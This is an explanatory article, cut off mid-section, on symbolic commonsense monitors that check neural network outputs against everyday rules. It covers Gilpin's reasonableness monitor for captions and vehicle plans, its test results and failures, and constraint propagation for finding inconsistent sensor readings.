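# Symbolic Commonsense Monitors for Neural Networks and LLM Agents

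## What is a commonsense monitor?

A commonsense monitor is a program that checks the outputs of another system, usually a neural network, against explicit rules about how the everyday world works. It tries to explain why an output makes sense and raises an alarm when it cannot. The monitor is separate from the network, with its own code and store of facts, and runs either while the system operates or afterwards on the system's logs. The computer scientist Leilani Gilpin developed the best-known version at MIT between 2018 and 2020 with self-driving cars in mind.

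A neural network learns its behaviour from examples. Nobody writes down steps for telling a bicycle from a pram, and the network's answer comes without a reason. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) notes that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. A printout of all those operations would be a perfectly accurate account of why the network answered "bicycle", but it would be no use to a human reader.

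Some of a neural network's errors are ordinary, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, but others would strike anyone as absurd. Gilpin's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), gives two hypothetical examples, a vision system that reports a mailbox crossing the street and one that reports an elephant in the sky. It also describes a real case from 2018, in which an Uber test car's software labelled the same pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object before a fatal collision. Self-driving cars still produce such incidents. Barmann's *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke* (2026) reported that a Zoox robotaxi drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene on June 20, 2026, and that the company then recalled its whole fleet. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) described a car that drove through the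 bollards to get out.

Anyone who knows a little about mailboxes, elephants and fires could object to any of this. Researchers call this commonsense knowledge, which consists of facts about the everyday world that are self-evident to people, such as that lemons are yellow or that animals can move. A commonsense monitor stores a small part of this knowledge in a form that a computer can apply.

### From output to verdict

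The common design has four steps, which *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) describes in a general form that engineers can adapt to different machines.

1. Translate the output into symbols. A symbol is a token with a fixed meaning that a program can match against other tokens, such as *wardrobe* or *chases*.
2. Add background knowledge. The program looks the symbols up in a knowledge base, a store of everyday facts in the same symbolic form. Gilpin's monitor uses ConceptNet, which is public and free.
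3. Apply rules. A rule is an if-then statement that produces a new fact whenever its conditions hold.
4. Return a verdict, reasonable or unreasonable, together with the chain of facts and rules behind it.

Suppose that an image-captioning network outputs "a wardrobe chases a dog". A very small monitor might contain the following.

```
Output:  wardrobe chases dog
Facts:   wardrobe is furniture
         furniture is lifeless
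Rule 1:  if X is Y, and Y is Z, then X is Z
Rule 2:  if X chases anything, then X moves by itself
Rule 3:  if X is lifeless, then X does not move by itself
```

The program now uses forward chaining, which means it keeps deriving new facts from the ones it has until nothing new follows or two facts conflict. Rule 1 combines the two stored facts into "wardrobe is lifeless", and Rule 3 then derives "wardrobe does not move by itself". Rule 2, applied to the caption, gives "wardrobe moves by itself". The last two facts contradict each other, so the verdict is "unreasonable", and the program can print the path that led there: chasing requires moving, a wardrobe is furniture, furniture is lifeless, and lifeless things do not move by themselves. *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a 2018 talk by Gilpin, contrasts this kind of output with a car's check-engine light, which comes on when something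 might be wrong but leaves the driver to guess what.

A program can also use rules in reverse. In this method, called backward chaining, it starts from a conclusion and looks for the rules and facts that would yield it. Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* uses backward chaining to test whether a car's passenger is safe. The program lists all the conditions for safety, such as having no large moving object close by, and checks them against the car's data.

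The wardrobe monitor breaks easily, and real monitors break in the same ways. If the wardrobe were a robot vacuum cleaner, which can chase a dog, Rule 3 could well produce a false positive, an alarm about a correct output. The usual fix is to make Rule 3 a default rule, which holds unless a stated exception applies, but then somebody has to write the exceptions.

If the caption is "a cat chases a dog" but the photograph shows an empty beach, Rule 2 still yields "cat moves by itself", and no other fact contradicts it. The result is a false negative, in which the monitor does not flag an error, and adding more facts about cats would not fix it. Gilpin defines reasonableness as abiding by a set of commonsense rules, and a false statement can meet that definition. She acknowledges in her thesis that real captioning systems often make this kind of error, describing a sensible scene that is not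 the one in the picture, and writes that checking for it is much harder.

Step one should be questioned more than it usually is, because every later step relies on its result. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and distances, not pixels. They want a perception component to supply a label such as "pedestrian" together with the evidence for it, an estimate of uncertainty, and the conditions under which the label is reliable, so that later components do not treat an uncertain label as fact.

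Even a confident label may not mean what the rule writer thinks it means. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same decision, training may leave the network with one internal symbol for the two. The car still stops correctly every time, but the shared symbol becomes a problem if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. A monitor that received this symbol could apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong decision, because the symbol doesn't distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

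### The founding idea

The wardrobe example involves checking for a contradiction, but Gilpin's original proposal, in the two-page conference paper *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018), was broader. It starts from a machine made of many cooperating parts. Each part should be able to explain the behaviour it observes in its neighbours, given their shared goal. If it can't, that is evidence that a part has failed or been subverted, or that communication between parts has broken down. The checking happens while the machine runs, not when its code is compiled.

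The argument for using a monitor is that testing cannot cover everything. A tester would have to think of the walking mailbox before testing for it. A monitor needs only the general rule that heavy lifeless things stay where they are, which also covers wardrobes and street lights.

Parts of the idea are older. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that an intelligent system needs negative expertise, or knowledge of pitfalls and what not to do, and he suggested dividing a complex system into parts that monitor one another. Engineers who practise model-based diagnosis compare a machine's behaviour with a model of how it should work, then reason from the mismatch to the broken component. This is abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Gilpin's proposal adds a conclusion to draw when abduction finds no explanation.

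That conclusion depends on the quality of the monitor's stored knowledge. An output may lack an explanation because the network went wrong, or because nobody entered the relevant fact. If a monitor raises an alarm only on a contradiction, a missing fact can let errors through. In the example above, the wardrobe would pass if "furniture is lifeless" were deleted. A monitor that requires positive support for every output would instead raise false alarms about good captions when facts are missing. The first prototype in Gilpin's thesis is closer to this second design, since it accepts a caption only when it can link the subject and the object to categories that the verb permits.

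### Rare and inexplicable

The term "anomaly detection" more often refers to statistical methods, which banks use to find fraud and network administrators use to find intruders. Most of the machine-learning methods don't need labelled examples of anomalies. They learn where ordinary data lie and flag whatever falls far outside that region. For example, they would typically flag a $9,000 payment from an account that has never spent more than $200 at once, and they can do so without representing what a payment is.

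For Gilpin, failures are "not necessarily outliers, but inexplicable instances", so an event's rarity does not determine whether it is a failure. A man leading a camel down a city street is rare, and a statistical detector might well flag him, but the scene breaks no rule about men, camels or streets. Gilpin's example of an inexplicable instance is a street light crossing the street. If a faulty camera system reported one a hundred times a day, a detector that learned from its data would come to treat moving street lights as normal, but a rule against them would fire every time.

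A statistical detector also needs plenty of data, whereas a rule needs none but has to be written by someone. Statistical methods tend to return a score, so an operator can adjust the threshold to trade missed errors against false alarms. Gilpin's monitor returns only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and she acknowledges in her thesis that reasonableness should be a score.

### Checking from outside

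A commonsense monitor works with a network's output and does not examine its internals. This distinguishes it from interpretability research, with which it is easily confused. Gilpin and colleagues define the goal of interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way that people can understand. Their second standard is completeness, and a description is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A commonsense monitor does not try to meet either standard.

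This lets the monitor work on a network whose owner keeps it secret, or on one that nobody understands. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) adopt the principle that monitoring "should not be invasive", so that engineers can attach a monitor to a working system without rebuilding it.

However, the monitor's reasons concern the network's output, not the network itself. The wardrobe monitor can show why wardrobes do not chase dogs, but not which pixels or training pictures led to the caption, so it doesn't give an engineer the cause of the error. Marra and colleagues similarly note that explanations from neurosymbolic AI systems, which join neural networks to symbolic reasoning, are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not account for how the network produced its symbols. In the terms of Gilpin's thesis, a single monitor returns a justification,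 which describes whether something is reasonable, rather than an explanation, which adds its causes, context or consequences.

Developers can build a requirement into a neurosymbolic network's architecture, impose it as a constraint during training, or check for it afterwards, as *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lays out. A monitor takes the last approach. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Penalties during training encourage compliance, but they permit trade-offs and guarantee nothing about the next output. An explicit layer that examines each output can restrict, repair or reject it. Any guarantee still holds only relative to the written specification and its assumptions about perception, so it depends on the translation in step one. A monitor that only raises an alarm does less than such a layer, because another component or a person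 must decide how to respond.

### Perceptions, plans and actions

The rules a monitor should contain depend on what it checks. A perception is a report about the world as it is, such as a label or a caption, so the rules for checking it describe what can exist or happen. In one of Gilpin's sample verdicts, the monitor rejects a moving laptop because a laptop cannot move on its own.

A plan is a proposal about what to do next. Gilpin and Kagal run the same monitor on plans and perceptions, but the log for a perception holds one state of the world, while the log for a plan holds two, the existing state and the intended next one. The rules also differ, and those for vehicle plans come from the Massachusetts driving manual. In one example, the monitor rejects "go" at a yellow light because yellow means "stop if safe". Traffic rules are easier to write down than common sense because a public authority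 has already written most of them.

An action is what the system does or is about to do. Robot engineers already use action monitoring, in which a program verifies an action's preconditions immediately before the robot carries it out. The stakes are higher for actions. Gilpin's thesis follows software engineers in distinguishing an error, which is an incorrect internal state and may harm nobody, from a failure, which is incorrect behaviour that others can observe and that has consequences. For example, a wrong label is an error, and it becomes a failure when the car acts on it.

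The two robotaxi incidents of 2026 show why checking perception alone would not be enough. Smoke across a road and a ring of bollards are both reasonable things for a camera to report. A monitor with rules only about what can exist would have passed both reports, whether or not they were accurate, and would not have caught the absurd action, which was to drive on. Software agents built on language models also act, through tool calls, which are structured requests such as one to cancel a booking. A tool call already specifies its operation and details as symbols, so much of the translation that a camera image requires is unnecessary.

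## How does a monitor judge a single output?

A camera image does need that translation, which makes up most of Gilpin's first monitor. She built the prototype with Jamie Macbeth and Evelyn Florentine, published it in 2018 and described it step by step in her thesis. A captioning network is meant to turn the image into a short English sentence, and the monitor then decides from that sentence alone whether what it describes could happen.

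### From sentence to frame

The sentence needs at least an actor and a verb. NLTK, a language-processing library, tags each word as a noun, a verb, a preposition and so on, and a few hand-written patterns group the tagged words into phrases. From "a mailbox crosses the street" the program extracts an actor (mailbox), a verb (cross) and the thing crossed (the street). A phrase such as "in a hurricane" goes into a separate slot for context.

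English has thousands of verbs, far too many to write rules for one at a time. Gilpin reduces them to conceptual primitives, a small set of basic acts that the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed in the early 1970s for representing what a sentence means, whatever language it is in. Schank's full set includes mental acts. Captions mostly describe physical ones, and the monitor uses five:

- MOVE: something changes place or moves part of its body (*move*, *go*, *action*).
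- PROPEL: something applies a force to another thing or strikes it (*propel*, *hit*).
- GRASP: something grips another thing or becomes attached to it (*grasp*, *grab*).
- INGEST: something passes from the outside of a thing to its inside (*eat*, *drink*, *ingest*).
- EXPEL: something passes from the inside of a thing to its outside (*expel*).

The words in brackets are anchors, which tie the primitives to ConceptNet, the public store of everyday facts. ConceptNet holds "is a" links between words, including verbs, such as "a sofa is a piece of furniture". The program reduces "crosses" to "cross", follows these links, and chooses the primitive whose anchor is the fewest links away.

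Gilpin picked the anchors partly for how well ConceptNet covers them. "Ingest" has very few links there, so she added "eat" and "drink". Schank separates moving a part of the body from changing location, but Gilpin merged the two into MOVE because she had trouble finding anchors that distinguished them. Some verbs need two primitives at once. When Lisa kicks a ball, she applies a force and the ball moves. The program cannot identify these verbs automatically, so Gilpin entered a few by hand.

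Nouns go through a similar search, with anchors such as *person*, *animal*, *object* and *vehicle*. The search code in the thesis's appendix first checks whether an anchor word occurs in the noun phrase, so a "stuffed animal" counts as an animal. If none does, the code queries ConceptNet, and if it finds no link to an anchor, it assigns a default category, apparently *object*. The program records the source of each category (a direct match, a ConceptNet link or the default), so anyone who doubts a verdict can check whether it rests on a stored fact or a guess.

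The result of all this is a frame, a primitive with its slots for actor, object and direction filled in.

### Who may do what

The monitor then checks whether the contents of each slot are allowed there. Gilpin's thesis lists these permissions by category. The table below groups them by primitive and omits two of the categories.

| Primitive | Who or what may do it | What it may be done to |
|---|---|---|
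| MOVE | person, animal, vehicle | person, animal, vehicle, plant, object |
| PROPEL | person, animal, vehicle, weather | person, animal, vehicle, plant, object |
| GRASP | person, animal, vehicle, object | person, animal, plant, object |
| INGEST | person, animal, vehicle | animal, plant, object |
| EXPEL | person, animal, vehicle | nothing |

Vehicles have their own category because Gilpin assumes a human is driving them. Without this category, ConceptNet would classify a car as an *object*, and the monitor would reject every caption in which a car drives down a road.

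A caption passes only if its actor and object each link to a category that the table permits. "A man pushes the wind" fails because of its object. "Push" leads to PROPEL, and a man may propel things, but the program finds no link from "wind" to anything that can be pushed.

Gilpin's defence slides write the rule for MOVE as a formula:

```
(x, hasProperty, animate) ∧ (x, locatedNear, y)
        ⇒ ((x, MOVE, y), isA, REASONABLE)
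```

In words, if x is animate and near y, then it is reasonable for x to move in relation to y. A caption is reasonable only if every such statement in it is reasonable.

The formula is a one-way implication, so it can establish that a caption is reasonable but not that it is unreasonable. The monitor returns "unreasonable" when it fails to find the link it needs. The thesis calls this a contradiction, but it is closer to a lack of support.

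The table has some odd consequences. "A ball hits a window" should fail because a ball is an object and objects are not allowed as actors of PROPEL, even though the thesis's own definition of PROPEL includes one moving thing striking another. "A bus eats a sandwich" should pass because a vehicle may be the actor of INGEST. That rule makes sense for a bus taking in passengers, but translating "eat" into INGEST loses the difference between eating and loading. A later version of the rules would reject the bus sentence because it requires food and drink to go in through a mouth or stomach. EXPEL has no permitted objects, even among the categories omitted here, so the table, read literally, rejects any sentence in which someone spits something out.

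These mistakes are small and easy to fix once someone notices them. They are also typical when five primitives represent all physical verbs. Each row has to be loose enough for every verb that maps to its primitive, so some absurd captions will get through.

### A mailbox in a hurricane

Gilpin's standard example is a mailbox that crosses the street. The table below follows it through the monitor twice, with and without a hurricane.

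| Step | "A mailbox crosses the street" | "A mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane" |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | actor: mailbox; verb: cross | the same, plus context: hurricane |
| Find the primitive | cross → MOVE | cross → MOVE |
| Find the category | mailbox → object | mailbox → object |
| Check the roles | fails, since an object may not be the actor of MOVE | fails for the same reason |
| Look for context | none | a hurricane can push things, so the primitive becomes PROPEL |
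| Check again | no second check | passes, since an object may be the object of PROPEL |
| Verdict | unreasonable | reasonable |

The two runs are identical until the monitor looks for context. The mailbox is still inanimate, but with the hurricane, the sentence describes something else moving the mailbox rather than the mailbox moving by itself. The thesis says only that the mailbox now satisfies the constraints for PROPEL. This must mean that the hurricane is now the actor, because the table still doesn't allow a mailbox to propel anything.

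The printed reasons follow the same steps. In the version Gilpin showed in her 2018 talk, the monitor rejects the plain caption because a mailbox is a thing "that cannot move on its own". It accepts the longer caption because "a hurricane can propel a stationary object to move".

This is a default rule with exceptions, and Gilpin wrote the exceptions (hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods) into the program by hand, without using ConceptNet. The table has no weights or sizes, so an anvil in a flood should pass as easily as a mailbox. The monitor uses context only to accept captions that failed the first check, never to reject ones that passed, so it judges "A man drinks coffee in a tornado" reasonable because men drink coffee.

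Objects also travel down roads for more common reasons than extreme weather, such as being carried by a truck. Gilpin's later tutorial slides, *XAI and Knowledge Graphs*, show a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. A captioning network that missed the truck might well report "a traffic light moves down the road", and the monitor would raise a false alarm about a true caption. The slides describe a better explanation, in which the lights are on top of the truck, are off, and move at the same speed as the truck. To produce this explanation, a monitor needs facts about the scene that the caption leaves out.

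### The general version

The prototype's rules are specific to captions, so Gilpin would have had to rewrite the program to check anything else. She and Lalana Kagal, one of her thesis supervisors, instead built a second version that stores the facts and the rules in separate files in standard formats.

The facts are in RDF, the Resource Description Framework, a web standard that stores all information as triples of subject, predicate and object. Gilpin gives the log for "a wall crossing the street", which in simplified form reads:

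```
my_actor     phrase    "a wall"
my_object    phrase    "the street"
move         actor     my_actor
move         object    my_object
move         verb      "cross"
```

The parsing, anchors and primitives are the same as before, and only the form of the result has changed. For a vehicle's plans, Gilpin added acts such as yielding, stopping and turning, and extended the context to include traffic lights, pedestrians and weather.

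The rules are written in AIR, a rule language for RDF data. AIR stands for "AMORD in RDF". Like AMORD, a problem solver from the 1970s, it keeps track of what each of its conclusions depends on. In plain English, the rule about pedestrians is as follows.

```
if      a pedestrian is in the path of my car
then    note "Pedestrian detected"
        my car does not comply with the safe-car policy
else    note "No obstructions"
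        my car complies with the safe-car policy
```

When a rule applies, the AIR reasoner records the rule, the facts that met its conditions and the attached note. A short script then combines the notes from all the rules that applied into a sentence, such as "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable". The record is a set of triples, so other programs can use it as input. Apart from the ability to swap rule sets, this is the main gain over the prototype.

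AIR records the inferences of a bad rule in the same way as those of a good one. The main text of Gilpin's thesis swaps the two outcomes of the pedestrian rule, so a car complies with the policy only if there is a pedestrian in front of it. The appendix has the rule right. Even the correct rule, taken alone, would fault a car that had stopped to let the pedestrian pass, because its condition does not check whether the car is moving. The verdict on a plan therefore depends on how the rules combine.

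Using the framework for a new machine requires a format for the machine's logs, matching background facts, and a set of rules in AIR. Gilpin took the driving rules from a state handbook, partly with a script. She warns that the parser may not work for a new machine and that someone may have to do the translation into RDF by hand.

### A hundred captions

Gilpin could not test the monitor on a deployed system, so she wrote her own test cases, based on interviews with potential customers. For perception, she wrote and labelled 100 descriptions, half reasonable and half unreasonable. The monitor judged 82 of them correctly, where guessing would have got about 50. Gilpin and Kagal report the same 82% for the general version.

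She traced 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and 4 to the parser. None came from the constraint table, perhaps because the same person wrote the table and the captions. By this count, a flawless knowledge base would have raised the score to 96.

According to Gilpin's slides, the captions averaged 4.47 words and used only 57 different words, including 35 nouns and 14 verbs. Only 23 captions had a prepositional phrase, so at most 23 could have involved the context check. A programmer could have sorted the 35 nouns into categories by hand in a few minutes and avoided most of the errors. Using ConceptNet despite its mistakes makes sense only if captions can contain any noun, and 35 nouns are too few to measure how often it fails in that case.

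The even split between reasonable and unreasonable captions also makes the monitor look better than it is. According to the thesis's breakdown, it wrongly rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable captions and wrongly accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones. If a captioning network produced 1,000 captions, 10 of them absurd, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 8 of the 10 and raise roughly 200 false alarms about the other 990. Only about one alarm in 25 would be genuine, so a driver would switch the monitor off. The proportion would barely change if the monitor had instead wrongly rejected 8 reasonable captions and wrongly accepted 10 unreasonable ones.

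### Twenty-four manoeuvres

Gilpin tested the monitor on vehicle plans covering every combination of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 combinations correctly.

The 100% score is much weaker evidence than the 82% on the captions, because there were only 24 cases and the rules cover every one. A lookup table with 24 rows would have scored the same without any reasoning. The inputs were also clean, with no pedestrian whom the camera had mistaken for a bicycle and no light hidden behind a truck. Gilpin and Kagal acknowledge that this result is expected with a countable set of rules and combinations, and that the more complex rules a real vehicle needs may make the monitor less accurate.

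The test has some value as a check on the software. It shows that the general version can take rules from a second domain and combine them without error, even when two rules conflict. For instance, at a green light with a pedestrian in the road, the monitor judges that waiting is reasonable, because drivers with a green light must still yield to people in the road. The test effectively proves that the monitor works for these 24 situations, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle others, such as a cyclist at a flashing yellow light.

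Gilpin also had 100 people rate how convincing the monitor's explanations were, which is a separate matter from whether its verdicts were right.

### The walking hamburger

The monitor's most instructive error was accepting "a hamburger crossing the street". Its printed reason was that a hamburger is "an animal that can move on its own".

ConceptNet contained a link from hamburger to food and another from food to animal. The program followed both, concluded that a hamburger is an animal, and found that an animal may be the actor of MOVE. Gilpin comments that the judgement is wrong although the reasoning is sound. Logicians would call the reasoning valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, and reserve "sound" for valid arguments whose premises are also true. Here the premise "food is an animal" is false, and reasoning correctly from it does not fix the error.

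Such a link may arise because some food was once an animal, and "food is an animal" could pass in everyday English as a loose way of saying so. The program treats the link as if it covered all food. Chains make this worse, because each link may be roughly right while the whole chain is nonsense. Gilpin has a related worry that the entries in ConceptNet are English words and phrases, while Schank's primitives are supposed to represent the concepts underneath. For example, a program that looks up "crane" may find facts about the bird or the machine.

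The same false fact can also cause the opposite error. An earlier version of the monitor had no conceptual primitives and compared facts about the actor and the object, such as where each is usually found. Gilpin's 2018 talk shows it rejecting "a penguin eats food". The monitor classified food as an animal that lives in the refrigerator and concluded that a penguin, which lives in Antarctica, could not be in the same place. The version with primitives should accept this caption despite the false fact, because its table allows one animal to eat another. Whether a mistake in the knowledge base causes a false alarm or a missed error depends on which rule uses it.

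Anyone who reads the monitor's printed reason in the hamburger case will spot the false premise at once, which a neural network's confidence score would not allow. But the monitor raised no alarm, so an engineer would find the mistake only by reading through the explanations of accepted captions, of which there would be a great many.

Gilpin was also experimenting with replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score based on GloVe, a set of word vectors from which a program can calculate how far apart two words are. Such a score might have marked the hamburger as a doubtful animal. But a number learned from statistics would also bring back some of the opacity that the symbolic monitor was supposed to avoid.

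### Plausible and false

With better facts, the monitor would have caught the hamburger error, but it could still accept a sensible caption for the wrong picture, such as "a cat chases a dog" for a photograph of an empty beach. To check a caption against its picture, engineers would need a second program that analyses the picture, presumably another neural network that can also make errors.

How much this matters in practice depends on which mistakes captioning networks make, and Gilpin did not test the monitor on machine-written captions. Those captions would probably have been harder for it in other ways too. Her appendix shows the parser's output for one real image caption, "A man looks at his cellphone while standing next to a motorcycle". The caption has twelve words and two verbs, and looking is not among the five acts that the monitor represents.

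Gilpin expects errors that sound sensible to be common. Her monitor caught 84% of absurd captions in the test. If one captioning error in twenty were absurd, a monitor with that rate would catch about 4% of all errors. The true share of absurd errors could be higher or lower, and it can't be estimated from her tests because she wrote all the captions herself.

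## How does constraint propagation find an inconsistency?

Constraint propagation applies many rules that connect quantities, such as the rule that distance equals speed multiplied by time. The program works out what each reading implies for the other quantities and looks for values that cannot both be right. This can catch errors that a monitor would miss if it checked one output at a time. Such a monitor would accept a speed reading of twelve metres per second from a stationary car, because that is a reasonable speed for a car. It would also accept a sensible caption for the wrong picture. Catching these errors requires a second source of information and a rule that connects the two sources.

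### Cells and propagators

*The Art of the Propagator* (Radul and Sussman, 2009) describes programs built as networks of cells and propagators. A cell stores the information gathered so far about one quantity, which may be nothing, a range or an exact number. Unlike a variable in most programming languages, a cell can get information from more than one place at a time. A propagator is a small program that connects several cells. When one of them changes, the propagator recalculates what it can and adds the result to the others.

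If a cell already holds a range and receives another, it keeps only the overlap. Radul and Sussman's example is an old puzzle about measuring a building's height with a barometer. Someone drops the barometer off the roof and times the fall at 2.9 to 3.1 seconds, which gives a height of 41.2 to 47.2 metres. Comparing the barometer's shadow with the building's gives 44.5 to 49.0 metres. The cell for the height then holds the overlap, 44.5 to 47.2 metres.

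The network can also calculate in any direction. A rule such as "speed × time = distance" consists of one propagator that multiplies and two that divide, all connected to the same three cells, so the network can calculate any one of the quantities from the other two. In the barometer example, it uses the better estimate of the height to refine the stopwatch reading, and calculates that the fall must have taken at least 3.01 seconds.

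The order in which information arrives doesn't affect what a cell ends up holding. Under the rules in Radul and Sussman's *Revised Report on the Propagator Model*, repetition doesn't affect it either, so a cell that receives the same range a hundred times holds what it held after the first.

### Keeping track of premises

If a range turns out to be wrong, the range alone doesn't show what caused the error. Each value therefore carries a list of its premises, which are labels for the inputs and assumptions used to derive it. When a propagator multiplies a speed that depends on a wheel sensor by a time that depends on a clock, the premises of the resulting distance include both the sensor and the clock.

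A truth maintenance system stores several values for one quantity, each with the premises it depends on. If a user switches off a premise, the system uses only the values that do not depend on it. Suppose the building's superintendent gives its height as exactly 45 metres, but air pressure readings at the top and bottom imply 46 to 50 metres. These values do not overlap, so the system records "superintendent" and "pressure" as a nogood set, a combination of premises that cannot all hold.

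The system stops and leaves the user to choose which of them to switch off. Without the superintendent, the best estimate is 46 to 47.2 metres, and without the pressure readings it is 45 metres.

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that kept reasoning from both heights could "prove" that the building was a mile tall. A truth maintenance system avoids this by rejecting only the conclusions that depend on the whole nogood set, so all other conclusions remain usable.

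If some of the premises are the program's own guesses, it can withdraw them without asking anyone. Radul and Sussman demonstrate this on a puzzle about which of five floors each of five tenants lives on. There are 3,125 possible arrangements, and a simple search would examine 582 before finding the answer. Their network found it after 63 contradictions, because each nogood set ruled out every other arrangement that included the same conflicting guesses.

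The list of premises sometimes includes an older reading that a newer one has made redundant. In a monitor, this would wrongly suggest that a working sensor might be faulty. Switching off the older reading's premise and checking again shows whether the result depended on it.

### A wheel sensor and a position sensor

Consider a car with a wheel sensor, a position sensor and a clock. Over two seconds, they give the following values.

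```
Rule:      speed × time = distance

speed      12 to 13 m/s   premises: wheel sensor, no slipping
time       2 s            premises: clock
distance   24 to 26 m     premises: wheel sensor, no slipping, clock
distance   15 to 17 m     premises: position sensor
```

A wheel sensor measures how fast the wheel turns, which gives the car's speed only if the tyre grips the road, so "no slipping" is a premise too.

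The two distance ranges do not overlap, so at least one of the four premises is false. If the wheel sensor is wrong, the car travelled 15 to 17 metres, and if the position sensor is wrong, it travelled 24 to 26 metres. Both explanations are consistent, so more evidence is needed to tell which premise is false.

Now suppose that an accelerometer puts the car's average speed over the same two seconds at 7.5 to 8.5 m/s. That implies 15 to 17 metres, exactly what the position sensor reported. Because cells ignore repetition, this agreement does not make the distance any more precise. What the accelerometer contributes is a new contradiction, with the wheel sensor's 12 to 13 m/s. If the clock is reliable, there are now two nogood sets:

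| Values that clash | Premises that cannot all hold |
|---|---|
| 24 to 26 m and 15 to 17 m | wheel sensor, no slipping, position sensor |
| 12 to 13 m/s and 7.5 to 8.5 m/s | wheel sensor, no slipping, accelerometer |

If only one premise is false, it must appear in both rows. Either the wheel sensor is faulty or the wheels are slipping, for example by spinning on ice faster than the car moves. The network cannot distinguish these cases. A reading from another driven wheel would help, since two sensors are unlikely to develop the same fault at once.

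Gilpin mentions that low tyre pressure can also cause a high wheel reading. A soft tyre has a smaller radius, so it has to turn faster to cover the same distance in the same time. But to explain the gap here, the radius would have to be at least 29% smaller than normal, far more than a soft tyre would cause.

The position sensor and the accelerometer could also both be wrong. If each failed independently on one trip in a thousand, both would fail on only one trip in a million. But their failures may not be independent. An accelerometer measures changes in speed, so the program also needs a starting speed. If that came from the position sensor, a single fault could produce both of the values that agree. The premise list would show this dependence only if the programmer had entered it.

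The width of the ranges also affects whether propagation finds a contradiction. If the wheel sensor were less precise and gave 8 to 13 m/s, the wheel-based distance would be 16 to 26 metres. This overlaps with the position sensor's range, so there would be no alarm, and the network would give a distance of 16 to 17 metres, which would look more precise because of a bad sensor. If the ranges are too narrow, ordinary noise produces contradictions.

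### Roots in circuit repair

The use of constraint propagation to find inconsistencies comes mostly from research in the 1970s and 1980s on finding faults in electronics. De Kleer (1976), in *Local Methods for Localizing Faults in Electronic Circuits*, calculated voltages and currents from a few measurements and looked for quantities that had been calculated in two ways. Both matching and conflicting values gave evidence about the components involved in the calculations. He used ranges to allow for measurement error and found that comparing them made the theory much more complicated. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described how a program can record the justification for each belief and trace any belief back to its assumptions.

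De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, combined these ideas into a general procedure. They call a set of parts that cannot all be working a conflict, and a set of broken parts that would explain every conflict a candidate. Their main example is a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders:

```
M1:  3 × 2 = 6
M2:  2 × 3 = 6
M3:  2 × 3 = 6
A1:  M1 + M2 = 12     measured: 10
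A2:  M2 + M3 = 12     measured: 12
```

The wrong output from A1 depends on M1, M2 and A1, so at least one of those is broken. The correct output from A2 shows that M2 cannot be the only broken part. If it were, it would have to produce 4 instead of 6 to bring A1's output down to 10, and then A2's output would also be 10, but it is 12. The simplest remaining candidates are A1 alone, M1 alone, or M2 together with either A2 or M3.

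The program then recommends the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average, based on how likely each part is to fail. In this circuit, that is the output of M1. If it reads 4, M1 is probably the faulty part, and if it reads 6, A1 probably is.

The procedure needs a description of how each part behaves when it works, but not a list of the ways it can break. Gilpin claims the same advantage for monitors over testing. But de Kleer and Williams assume that a part's behaviour does not change over time, which excludes intermittent faults. A tyre slipping for half a second is an intermittent fault, so a program that monitors a car has to treat each stretch of time separately.

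### From a car's log to a story

Gilpin applied propagators to cars before she built the reasonableness monitor. The project began with *Getting Up to Speed on Vehicle Intelligence* (Gilpin and Yuan, 2017), and her thesis gives a fuller account. The aim was to explain an accident afterwards from the car's records, for people such as police officers and insurers.

A car's components exchange messages over an internal network called the CAN bus, and a log of these messages shows what each component reported and when. Gilpin and her collaborators simulated a car in the video game engine Unity and generated a similar log, with nine readings every 0.005 seconds, or about 24,000 readings in 13 seconds of driving. Gilpin summarized a skid of about that length in 13 lines.

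The program smooths the data and applies simple rules to find the intervals in which the driver was braking, accelerating or turning. It then compares these intervals using standard time relations ("before", "overlaps", "during" and so on) to find combinations of interest, such as braking during a turn.

Next, the program replaces most of the numbers with descriptions of change. *Causal Reasoning and Rationalization in Electronics* (1978) describes QUAL, a program that analyses circuits using only four values: increasing, decreasing, unchanging and unknown. Gilpin takes her version of this qualitative algebra from de Kleer's doctoral thesis. An increase plus either another increase or no change is an increase. An increase plus a decrease is unknown, because the result depends on which is larger.

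She added further sets of values for direction, position and mechanical action. The values for mechanical action include "tightening" and "loosening" instead of "increasing" and "decreasing", mainly because "increasing a caliper" doesn't make sense to a reader.

These descriptions feed two models made of propagators. The mechanical model covers the brakes, steering and engine. Under one of its rules, a wheel rotates faster when its tyre pressure falls and slower when the pressure rises. Engaging the brakes slows the wheels, but slowing wheels do not prove that anyone braked, since the car may be going uphill. When a user asks about the brake hydraulics during a braking interval, the program reports that the pressure is increasing and gives the change in braking during that interval as its premise.

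The physics model uses accelerometer readings to calculate the forces on each wheel. It is included because the mechanical model can indicate that the wheels are speeding up or slowing down but cannot represent a loss of grip.

### An account of a skid

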